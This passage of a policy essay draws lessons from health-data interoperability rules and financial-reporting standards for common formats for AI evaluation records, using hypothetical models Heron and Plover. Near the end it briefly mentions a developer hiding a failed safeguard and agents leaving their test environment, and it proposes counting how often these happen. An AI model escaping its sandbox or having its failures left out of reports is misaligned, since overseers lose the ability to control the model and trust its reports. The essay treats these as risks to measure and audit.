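Only about a quarter of hospitals did all four in 2015, although more than four-fifths had the software. In 2025, sixteen years after HITECH, about a quarter still did not do all four. Integration has been the hardest part and has barely improved since 2022. A hospital can send a document that only a person can read, but software can file another hospital's data in the right place only if both hospitals use the same fields in the same way.

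HITECH's designers partly caused this gap by paying hospitals for steps such as collecting data, adopting secure email and tracking the number of messages they sent. A hospital could complete every step and still be unable to use its neighbour's records. *The digital divide* notes that some people called this a "check the box" programme, and that it had no requirements for the results that shared data could bring.

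A hospital that buys a records system can also use it on the first day, whatever other hospitals do. Being able to exchange records is worth little until many other hospitals can too, which is the problem of critical mass again. Exchange may even hurt a hospital, because patients can leave more easily when their records are easy to transfer. The researchers who credited HITECH with the rise in adoption did not claim that it had done the same for exchange. Healthcare Dive quotes their caution that "real challenges remain, particularly in the domains of interoperability and usability".

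Even when hospitals exchange records, clinicians may not use them. In 2023, when 70% of hospitals did all four things, only 43% exchanged records routinely, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital interoperability push moving from adoption to 'routine' use, ONC says*. Only 42% said their clinicians used outside data when treating patients. Among hospitals that exchanged routinely, the figure was 70%, so nearly a third of them had working connections but did not report that clinicians used the data.

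These are hospitals' own answers to a survey, and the official adoption figures have a weakness too. Healthcare Innovation's *ONC* reports that more than 99% of hospitals had certified systems by 2024, over ten times the share with electronic records in 2008. But up to 2013, *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* counts hospitals with a system that performed certain functions, and from 2014 it counts those with a certified system. Adoption clearly rose enormously, but the "ten times" figure compares shares measured under different definitions. Counts of AI developers using a common format will probably have the same problem when the format changes.

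### A better format and a list of what to share

In 2011, HL7 began work on a new standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), which lets one program query another and get an immediate answer. *Patient-Centered Radiology with FHIR* gives the example of finding out who is currently in a hospital. A program using FHIR can request the list directly, while one using version 2 has to process a stream of messages about admissions and discharges to work it out.

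HL7 published a first version of FHIR in 2013 and another in 2015. According to *Musculoskeletal Disorder (MSD) Health Data Collection, Personalized Management and Exchange*, the Argonaut project produced guides that showed software developers how to use the standard. HL7 also created a way to rate how mature each part of FHIR was, so that people could test and refine new parts. This is the best evidence in the history for voluntary work, because a private body replaced its own failed standard with a good one and companies helped to make it usable.

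Federal rules then gave software companies a stronger reason to use FHIR. The 21st Century Cures Act made application programming interfaces, the connections through which programs exchange data, a condition of certification. ONC chose FHIR as the basis for these interfaces. It also publishes the United States Core Data for Interoperability, a standard list of the health data that systems should be able to exchange, and oversees a national framework for exchanging it.

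FHIR provides the format's data structure, the core data set provides its fields and their definitions, and the national framework provides a route for exchanging the data. None of them specifies how to take a patient's blood pressure. Medicine could mostly leave measurement out because clinicians already agreed on it well enough to use one another's readings, but AI evaluators have not reached that level of agreement.

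It is hard to say how much of the rise in exchange came from these rules. The share of hospitals doing all four things more than doubled between 2015 and 2019, and ONC's figures have no comparison group like the one in the HITECH study. Better software, patients' expectations and the earlier payments may all have contributed.

Old formats also stay in use long after better ones appear. *Patient-Centered Radiology with FHIR* describes version 2 as the predominant standard in use, while *Musculoskeletal Disorder (MSD) Health Data Collection* calls it out of date. Both may well be right. ONC is now trying to speed up the change with its October 2026 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, which removes many requirements that don't involve FHIR. In the rule, ONC also promises to build future requirements on FHIR.

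### The ban on information blocking

Some organisations had the software and a suitable format but still didn't share data. The Cures Act therefore banned information blocking, which means interfering with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban has exceptions, for example to protect privacy or security. ONC's rules on blocking began to apply on 5 April 2021.

The penalties took much longer. The fines for software developers and exchange networks date from September 2023, and the cuts in Medicare payments for hospitals and doctors from mid-2024 (Alston & Bird, 2026). In February 2026, nearly five years after the ban took effect, the official in charge of health IT, Thomas Keane, said that the government had taken no enforcement action since Congress passed the act (Spencer Fane, *Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon*). At the same meeting, he announced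 that his office was sending out notices of investigation (Holland & Knight, *The Wait Is Over*, 2026).

By the end of March 2026, the government's website had received 1,792 possible claims of information blocking, according to ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026). Patients made 1,096 of them. Hospitals, doctors and other providers were the subject of 1,407 claims, and developers of certified software were the subject of 293. ONC stresses that these are allegations, and that counting a claim doesn't mean anyone has investigated it.

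The ban may have changed some behaviour anyway. Olsen (2026) reports in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* that fewer exchange networks complained of blocking, though ONC said some companies might still do it frequently. Companies may have changed their practices because they expected fines or because FHIR made sharing easier.

By then four bodies shared the power over health data, and each depended on the others.

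| Body | What it could do | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| HL7 | Write and revise the message standards | Make anyone use them |
| ONC | Decide what certified software must do, and collect complaints of blocking | Force a company to seek certification |
| The Medicare agency | Pay hospitals, or pay them less | Act directly against software companies |
| The health department's inspector general | Investigate blocking, and fine developers and networks | Fine hospitals and doctors for blocking |

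This arrangement worked well when the government was handing out money, because hospitals came forward to collect it, but badly for punishment. Nearly four in five complaints were about providers, which the inspector general can't fine, so a hospital that blocks records faces a penalty only if Medicare then reduces its payments. Each complaint has to pass from one office to another, each with its own priorities.

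### A compulsory form for AI tools, and its removal

ONC has also run a small experiment with a common format for AI. From January 2025, certified records software that offered a predictive tool, such as a warning that a patient may be developing sepsis, had to show users 31 standard facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists them as including:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
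- its intended use, and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how its developer had tested it, and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

This is close to what people want from frontier developers, and a regulator made it compulsory. ONC's October 2026 rule removes the requirement from 28 December, after just under two years. It also removes a duty on developers to manage the tools' risks.

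ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already dealt with the safety of algorithms. The whole rule removes 14 of the 60 certification requirements and revises seven. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the expected savings at $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. Most of the other requirements have nothing to do with AI, so these figures aren't the cost of the model cards.

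A large majority of commenters opposed the proposal to drop the cards. Some argued that ONC had the wrong reader in mind, because the people who needed the cards were the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety. This seems right. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study a tool's training data, but a purchasing committee does, and it can later compare the developer's promises with how the tool performed. ONC counted how often people opened the cards at the bedside, which was a poor measure of their value.

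Nonalgorithmic also points out that the Food and Drug Administration does not review many of these tools as medical devices. A hospital that still wants the 31 facts will have to require them in its contracts. Large hospital groups can probably do that, and they can copy ONC's list instead of writing their own. Small hospitals have less bargaining power. If groups change the list in different ways, developers will again have to fill in several forms.

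ONC abolished this format before anyone had much time to evaluate it, so regulators' formats are less permanent than the argument about lock-in suggests.

### How far AI developers resemble hospitals

The most obvious difference is that the government had to persuade more than 4,000 hospitals under HITECH, while only a few companies train frontier models. Their representatives could meet and agree on the fields for a hacking test in an afternoon if they wanted to. But a large AI developer staying out would also matter more, because readers would lose a good part of what they wanted to compare, while the damage from one hospital staying out is mostly local.

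AI developers also have no equivalent of Medicare. Governments buy AI models, but no single public customer pays for most of their use. A government could still offer a subsidy. Plover's maker would lose $3 million a year by switching, so a payment slightly above that should persuade it to switch. Paying ten developers as much would cost about $30 million a year, far less than HITECH cost.

But subsidies would often go to the wrong companies. Most hospitals that lacked electronic records needed help with the cost. A frontier developer can already afford to fill in a form, and if it refuses, it is probably because of what the form would reveal. The more dangerous its model looked, the more it would want to be paid. Voters might also object to giving millions of dollars to some of the world's richest companies for disclosing how many attempts a model had. Subsidies make more sense for small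 developers and independent evaluators, who may lack the staff to convert their records.

A government could copy the indirect part of HITECH instead and attach conditions to the money it gives customers. Medicare could pay more to hospitals that buy AI tools only from companies that supply a standard record of their tests. Heron's maker might then produce the record to help it sell to hospitals, and other customers could read it too. This wouldn't help with a model that its developer uses only internally.

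A payer can find out how AI tools perform, as Medicare has in its WISeR pilot, which tests tools that decide whether to approve treatment in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, Medicare's records show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after human reviewers looked at the rest. The reviewers therefore overturned about 58% of the AI's decisions not to approve. Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved within three months. Medicare had this information, but the public learned it only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

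Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for AI than for health care. A developer that shares the full log of a hacking test might help a competitor or an attacker, whereas a hospital that shares a record is usually helping someone treat its own patient. Patients also know when a hospital has refused to send their records, and they made most of the complaints about blocking. Nobody outside the company that makes Plover knows that the company has left out a failed safeguard or a second set of results. An AI regulator that waited for complaints would hear mainly from employees willing to risk their jobs, so it would need to inspect records itself.

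A government that wants common formats for AI could repeat HITECH's mistake by counting the companies that have published a report. The percentage would soon be high, but the government would learn more by giving Heron's record to an evaluator who had never spoken to its maker and asking what the score would be with one attempt instead of ten. If the evaluator couldn't work it out, the form would need changing, no matter how many companies had filled it in.

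## Whether a mandated format makes companies comparable, on the evidence of financial reporting

A company that sells shares to the American public must measure its profit by set rules, pay an outside auditor to check the result, and file the figures in a form that software can read. It can't opt out, as American hospitals could by turning down the government's money and keeping their paper records. Researchers have had years to study whether these duties make companies easier to compare.

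### How a private board's rules became binding

Federal law lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, prescribe how companies prepare their accounts and what their financial statements contain. The SEC has mostly let accountants write the standards, and since 1973 it has treated those of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit body, as authoritative.

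Congress gave this arrangement a firmer legal basis after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets the SEC recognise a private body's standards as "generally accepted". To qualify, the body must have trustees who serve the public interest, most of whom have had no ties to an accounting firm for two years. It must be able to change its standards promptly by majority vote, and must consider whether they keep up with business and with international practice. The SEC (2003) decided that FASB and its parent foundation qualified. American public companies must therefore follow FASB's standards unless the SEC directs otherwise.

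The SEC can still write accounting standards itself or recognise another board. It expects a say before the foundation appoints anyone to FASB. It also refers problems to FASB and expects a prompt explanation if FASB declines to address them. But it doesn't dictate the solution, and in 2003 it described its past rejections of FASB standards as rare.

FASB doesn't depend on donations from the companies that use its standards. According to an SEC review, Section 109 of the act requires companies that issue securities to pay a share of an annual fee, which can't exceed the board's recoverable budget expenses. A company that dislikes a new standard therefore can't threaten to stop paying.

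Auditors check whether companies have followed the standards. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2021), firms that audit public companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects them, sets auditing standards and can take enforcement action.

| Power | Who holds it in American accounting |
|---|---|
| Reach the producer | The SEC, over companies that sell securities to the public |
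| Demand the evidence | The SEC, through compulsory annual and quarterly reports |
| Specify the form | FASB, although the SEC can overrule it |
| Verify | Auditors, whom the PCAOB inspects, and the SEC's own reviewers |
| Punish failure | The SEC for companies, the PCAOB for auditors |
| Revise the form | FASB, with money from the compulsory fee |

Several bodies share power over American accounting standards, as several do over health data, but the arrangement works better in accounting, partly because the SEC could set the standards itself if it had to. FASB therefore has good reason to deal with urgent problems, and companies can't escape a standard by persuading FASB to do nothing.

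### Measuring alike and tagging alike

Accounting standards determine how companies measure figures such as revenue. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription for $300 on 1 January. It could report $300 of revenue this year, or $100 this year and $100 in each of the next two. If two rivals chose differently, the one that reported everything at once would appear to be growing faster. A standard makes both spread the revenue over the three years.

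In 2009, the SEC also began phasing in a requirement that companies file their financial statements in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format in which each figure carries a machine-readable tag from a standard list. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016), companies with at least $5 billion of publicly held shares went first, other large companies with more than $700 million followed in 2010, and smaller ones joined in 2011.

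An XBRL tag doesn't change the figure it describes, so if a company has counted its subscription revenue too early, tagging only makes the wrong figure available to more people.

No standard list covers every business, so companies can create custom tags, but only when no suitable standard tag exists. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a series of staff analyses, repeats the agency's warning that custom tags could make companies harder to compare. SEC staff reported in *Inappropriate Use of Custom Tags for Provision (Benefit) for Credit Losses* (2024) that some companies had created custom tags for the money they set aside against bad loans, although standard tags existed.

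Suppose two banks, Alder and Birch, have each set aside $40 million for loans they have made and $10 million for loans they have promised but not yet paid out.

| | Amount at each bank | Alder's tag | Birch's tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans already made | $40 million | Standard | Standard |
| Loans promised | $10 million | Standard | Custom |
| Total | $50 million | Standard | Custom |

An analyst's program searches for the standard total and finds $50 million for Alder and nothing for Birch. If it then adds up the standard parts it can find, it gets $40 million for Birch, making Birch seem to have set aside a fifth less than Alder. Both banks followed the same accounting standard and added correctly. Anyone who opened the two reports would see that the totals match, but tagging is meant to save people from opening thousands of reports.

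Custom tags are still common. SEC staff found that they made up 18% of the average company's tags in 2017 and 17% in 2019, and that their use rose in 2020. XBRL US (2025), the American branch of the group behind the format, gives the SEC's later figures as 18% for 2023 and 17% for 2024. The earlier counts excluded text tags and the later ones apparently don't, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Many custom tags are legitimate because they describe something peculiar to one company, but a program that reads only standard tags still misses about one in six of the average company's tags, about fifteen years after the mandate began.

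Small companies had the most trouble at first. The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates*, from 2014, found that smaller filers made up 96% of the companies that had created more than half of their tags themselves, while large companies' use of custom tags had fallen steadily. Staff thought smaller filers used more custom tags partly because the market for filing software was still developing, which suggests that good tools can matter as much as the rule.

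Companies also made ordinary mistakes. By 2010, checkers had counted about 18,000 errors in the early filings, or about 1% of the tags. Most, such as a wrong plus or minus sign, were easy to fix. The SEC's *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* lists reminders about negative values in 2016 and 2017, about scaling in 2016 and 2019, and about dates in 2018 and 2022. Entering $45 million as $45 billion is a scaling error, and a simple validator would miss it because both are numbers in the right field.

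### Who gained from the tags

The SEC hoped XBRL would help small investors catch up with large ones. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White tested this by looking at the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell a share. Dealers widen the gap when they fear the other party knows more than they do.

Blankespoor, Miller and White compared companies that had to use XBRL with matched companies that didn't yet have to, before and after the mandate. In the first year, bid-ask spreads around annual reports widened for the XBRL companies relative to the others. Trading also fell, especially in small lots. The mandate was meant to reduce large investors' advantage over small ones, but it probably increased it, because large investors had the staff and software to use the new data and small investors didn't.

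The mandate came soon after the 2008 financial crisis, which could have distorted the comparison, but the results were similar without financial firms or filings from late 2008. There were also signs that the effect shrank in later years. In a Columbia University survey from that period, only about two of 26 analysts and investors (8%) used XBRL data in their work.

Tagging seems to have become more useful as the format improved. In 2018, the SEC required a format that puts the tags in the report people read instead of in a separate file. According to the American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption*, share prices then reflected the information in companies' filings sooner.

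Researchers disagree about whether tagging made companies more comparable. *Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability* (Dhole, Lobo and colleagues, 2015) found that comparability declined in the first years. *Impact of XBRL on Financial Statement Structural Comparability* found a consistent improvement in the comparability of how companies structure their statements. These findings can both be right, because companies may arrange their statements more alike while the figures remain hard to compare.

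Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that companies also put more numbers in their footnotes once they had to tag them in detail in XBRL, compared with similar companies that didn't yet have to. This is encouraging for people who want a common schema for AI tests, since it suggests that a mandated format can lead companies to disclose more information as well as organise it.

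### Whether the standards or the enforcers did the work

The International Accounting Standards Board, part of a private foundation, writes measurement rules called International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). EU Regulation 1606/2002 required most companies listed in the EU to use them in their group accounts for financial years starting in 2005 or later.

The EU kept a veto over new international accounting standards, through a process called endorsement. A new standard binds European companies only after the European Commission adopts it, following a vote by a committee of member states. Among other requirements, the standard must be compatible with a "true and fair view" of a company's finances, serve the European public good and produce comparable information. In 2004, the Commission adopted IAS 39, a disputed standard on financial instruments, but left out some of its provisions.

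In the United States, by contrast, a new FASB standard takes effect unless the SEC objects. This is faster, but the European method makes it harder for a private board to change the law on its own. However, when the Commission drops a provision, European companies may no longer follow quite the same standard as everyone else.

By 2008, more than 100 countries had adopted International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) or decided to, which gave researchers a large natural experiment. Many studies measured liquidity, which is how cheaply and easily investors can trade a company's shares. Liquidity should rise if investors trust and understand the accounts, because they then worry less about trading with someone better informed.

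*Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) compared more than 3,100 companies that had to switch to IFRS, across 26 countries, with companies that hadn't switched. Three of its four measures of liquidity improved by about 3% to 6%. But the gains appeared only in countries with strict enforcement and strong incentives for companies to be open.

When IFRS became compulsory, companies that had already adopted it voluntarily gained more than those that had to switch, even though the early adopters' accounting hadn't changed. They might have benefited because investors could now compare them with more companies, a network effect that supporters of common formats hope for. Daske and colleagues looked for this effect but couldn't find statistical support for it. They suspected that some countries had toughened enforcement at the same time, and warned against crediting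 IFRS alone.

Two of the same researchers investigated that suspicion with a third in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013), which covered 56 countries from 2001 to 2009. Regulation 1606/2002 required member states to ensure that companies complied but did not specify how, so some did much more than others. The researchers surveyed securities regulators and PricewaterhouseCoopers accountants to find out which countries had made substantial changes to enforcement, such as setting up a new agency or reviewing accounts without waiting for a complaint. They could then separate the effects of these changes from the effects of adopting IFRS.

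| What the country changed | Countries | Did liquidity rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and enforcement together | Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK | Yes, by 18% to 23% |
| Standards, without a substantial change in enforcement | Most other countries that adopted IFRS | Little evidence of it |
| Standards first, enforcement later | Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey, among others | Yes, around the change in enforcement |
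| Enforcement only | Japan | Yes |

In the five countries that adopted IFRS and changed enforcement together, trading costs for the median company fell by between $110,000 and $290,000 a year. Countries that already had capable regulators but made no substantial change in enforcement saw no clear benefit from the new standards. Companies that had already adopted IFRS voluntarily gained only where enforcement changed.

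Christensen and colleagues concluded that the standards were unlikely to be an important cause of the gains. Their conclusion about enforcement was more cautious, because the countries that strengthened it may also have changed other things, such as their rules for auditors. They also admitted that deciding which changes count as substantial is somewhat subjective.

Other researchers give the standards more credit. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, read the same evidence as pointing to both the standards and enforcement. Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024), in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, reproduced the main results with their own data, then looked at a shorter period, 2005 to 2007, and compared companies by how much their shares cost to trade. The gain in liquidity was about three times as large for companies near the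 expensive end as for those near the cheap end. It also appeared in EU countries that hadn't toughened enforcement, including ones with weaker regulators. Outside the EU, they found only limited evidence of a benefit. The standards therefore probably helped some companies even without tougher enforcement, especially those that investors found hardest to judge.

Liquidity is only indirect evidence of comparability, because investors may trade more easily for other reasons. Stefano Cascino and Joachim Gassen studied comparability itself. In an article for the LSE's business blog, they called the improvement across all the companies that had to adopt IFRS "marginal". Only companies with strong incentives to comply became significantly more comparable. They judged those incentives by a company's auditor, the independence of its board and whether a government owned part of it. The improvement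 was also larger in countries with tighter enforcement.

However, listed companies that adopted IFRS became less comparable with private companies in their own countries, which kept using national rules. An AI law that covered only the largest developers could have the same effect if small developers kept using older formats.

*Meta analysis of the Impact of Adoption of IFRS* lists two studies that found an increase in comparability and two that found a decrease. But the studies that separate the effect of standards from that of enforcement give good reason to doubt that a common rule has much effect when nobody checks whether companies follow it. Accounting rules leave managers a lot of discretion, and new rules don't change what they want investors to believe. Plover's maker would have the same discretion under a rule on how to count attempts if no outsider read its logs.

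### Two newer formats that bind nobody yet

Banks have much the same problem with incident reports as AI developers do. The Bank for International Settlements' *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) explains that financial authorities developed their approaches to reporting independently. A bank may therefore have to describe the same cyberattack differently for several countries.

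In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published FIRE, a common format for reporting cyberattacks and other operational failures. The FSB (2025) designed it to work with existing systems so that authorities could introduce it in stages. According to an unofficial guide, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange*, the format has 87 items. Of these, 19 are essential in a bank's first report, 33 in the next and 48 in the last. The bank can send the basic facts while it is still working out the cause. Even the first report covers far more than the four items in California's AI law.

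The FSB can't make any country use its *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025), which states that the FSB's decisions aren't binding. National regulators can decide how much of FIRE to adopt, if any, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes finalised format for FIRE framework* (2025).

Partial adoption could even add paperwork. GFMA (2024), a trade association for large financial firms, pointed out that its members would have to keep their old processes in some countries and build new ones for FIRE in others. It welcomed the Bank of England's effort to make a proposed template as compatible with FIRE as possible. AI regulators could likewise make their templates compatible with the OECD's framework, even if they wanted extra fields of their own.

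Agencies of a single government can also take years to agree. The Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 required American financial regulators to set common data standards. Nine agencies finished the joint rule in June 2026, more than three years later, according to FedScoop's *After financial agencies’ ‘Herculean effort’ on joint data standards, the wait begins*. In XBRL US's (2026) summary, the rule identifies organisations by the Legal Entity Identifier, an international code, and calls for schemas that clearly define what each item of data means.

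The joint rule took effect on 1 October 2026 (KPMG), but it does not by itself require any company or local government to report anything differently. Each agency must first take further action to apply the standards to the information it collects (SEC, 2026). A representative of government finance officers, who would have to do some of the reporting, was "pleasantly surprised" to find no mandates in the rule (O'Donnell (2026), in *SEC establishes joint data standards as required under FDTA*).

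A common identifier would be useful for AI too, because one product name can cover several versions of a model. Regulators could require a permanent code for each version without settling how to test it.

### What carries over to AI testing

Most parts of the financial system have a rough equivalent in AI testing.

| Financial reporting | AI testing |
|---|---|
| Accounting standards | Rules on tasks, attempts, tools and scoring |
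| XBRL tags | A schema such as the one in *Every Eval Ever* |
| Custom tags | Metrics and tests that only one developer uses |
| Audit | An outsider who reads the logs or reruns the test |
| Inspection of auditors | Proposals to license or accredit evaluators |

American companies had decades of common accounting standards before the SEC asked them to tag their figures. AI researchers are working in the opposite order, with a working schema but few agreed rules for measurement. Heron's score of 61 and Plover's score of 46 could carry identical tags and still reflect different numbers of attempts. This is a worse problem than Alder and Birch's, because correcting Birch's tags would make their figures match.

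The early XBRL results also suggest that publishing AI records in a common schema may first help the organisations with the most technical staff. Large customers and rival developers could analyse the files immediately, while a small hospital might need someone to build a simple comparison tool.

An AI evaluator has one advantage over a financial auditor. An evaluator with access to the same version of Heron can repeat the hacking test, whereas an auditor can't rerun a company's year to see whether it earns the same profit.

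A government could copy the arrangement with FASB by recognising a private board's rules for AI tests and making developers fund the board. The government would have to change the conditions for independence, because Section 108 limits trustees with ties to accounting firms but not those from companies that publish accounts. For AI, a board full of developers' employees would be at least as worrying as one full of evaluators. The government would also need the legal power to write the rules itself, or it would have much less influence over a board that delayed.

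The comparison between financial reports and AI evaluations is limited because their figures measure different things. Financial reports use money, so Alder can add $40 million for one kind of loan to $10 million for another and get a meaningful total. A developer can't do the same with a hacking score of 61 and a virology score of 44. A model that scores 60 also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30, because the extra tasks might be trivial or might be exactly what an attacker needs.

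Developers could try to express risk in money by multiplying the chance of a disaster by its cost. Suppose both makers consider a cyberattack that would cause $100 billion of damage. Heron's maker puts the chance at one in a million a year, which gives an expected annual loss of $100,000. Plover's maker puts it at one in 10,000, which gives $10 million. The companies used the same unit and formula, but their results differ a hundredfold because they estimated different probabilities, which neither knows how to measure. The difference could mean that Plover is more dangerous or only that its maker forecasts more cautiously.

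Accounts contain forecasts too, such as Alder's $50 million estimate of how much its borrowers will fail to repay. But a bank makes thousands of loans, and within a few years most borrowers have either repaid or defaulted, so an auditor can compare the bank's past estimates with its losses and see whether its managers are usually too optimistic. Nobody can check a forecast of a one-in-a-million catastrophe this way.

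Some AI failures happen often enough that forecasts of their rates can be checked, such as the rate at which a safeguard fails or the number of times agents leave their test environment per million runs. A developer could forecast these rates for the next three months and then report the actual rates, using the same definitions. An outside auditor could check the counts against the logs, and readers could learn which developers' forecasts to trust.
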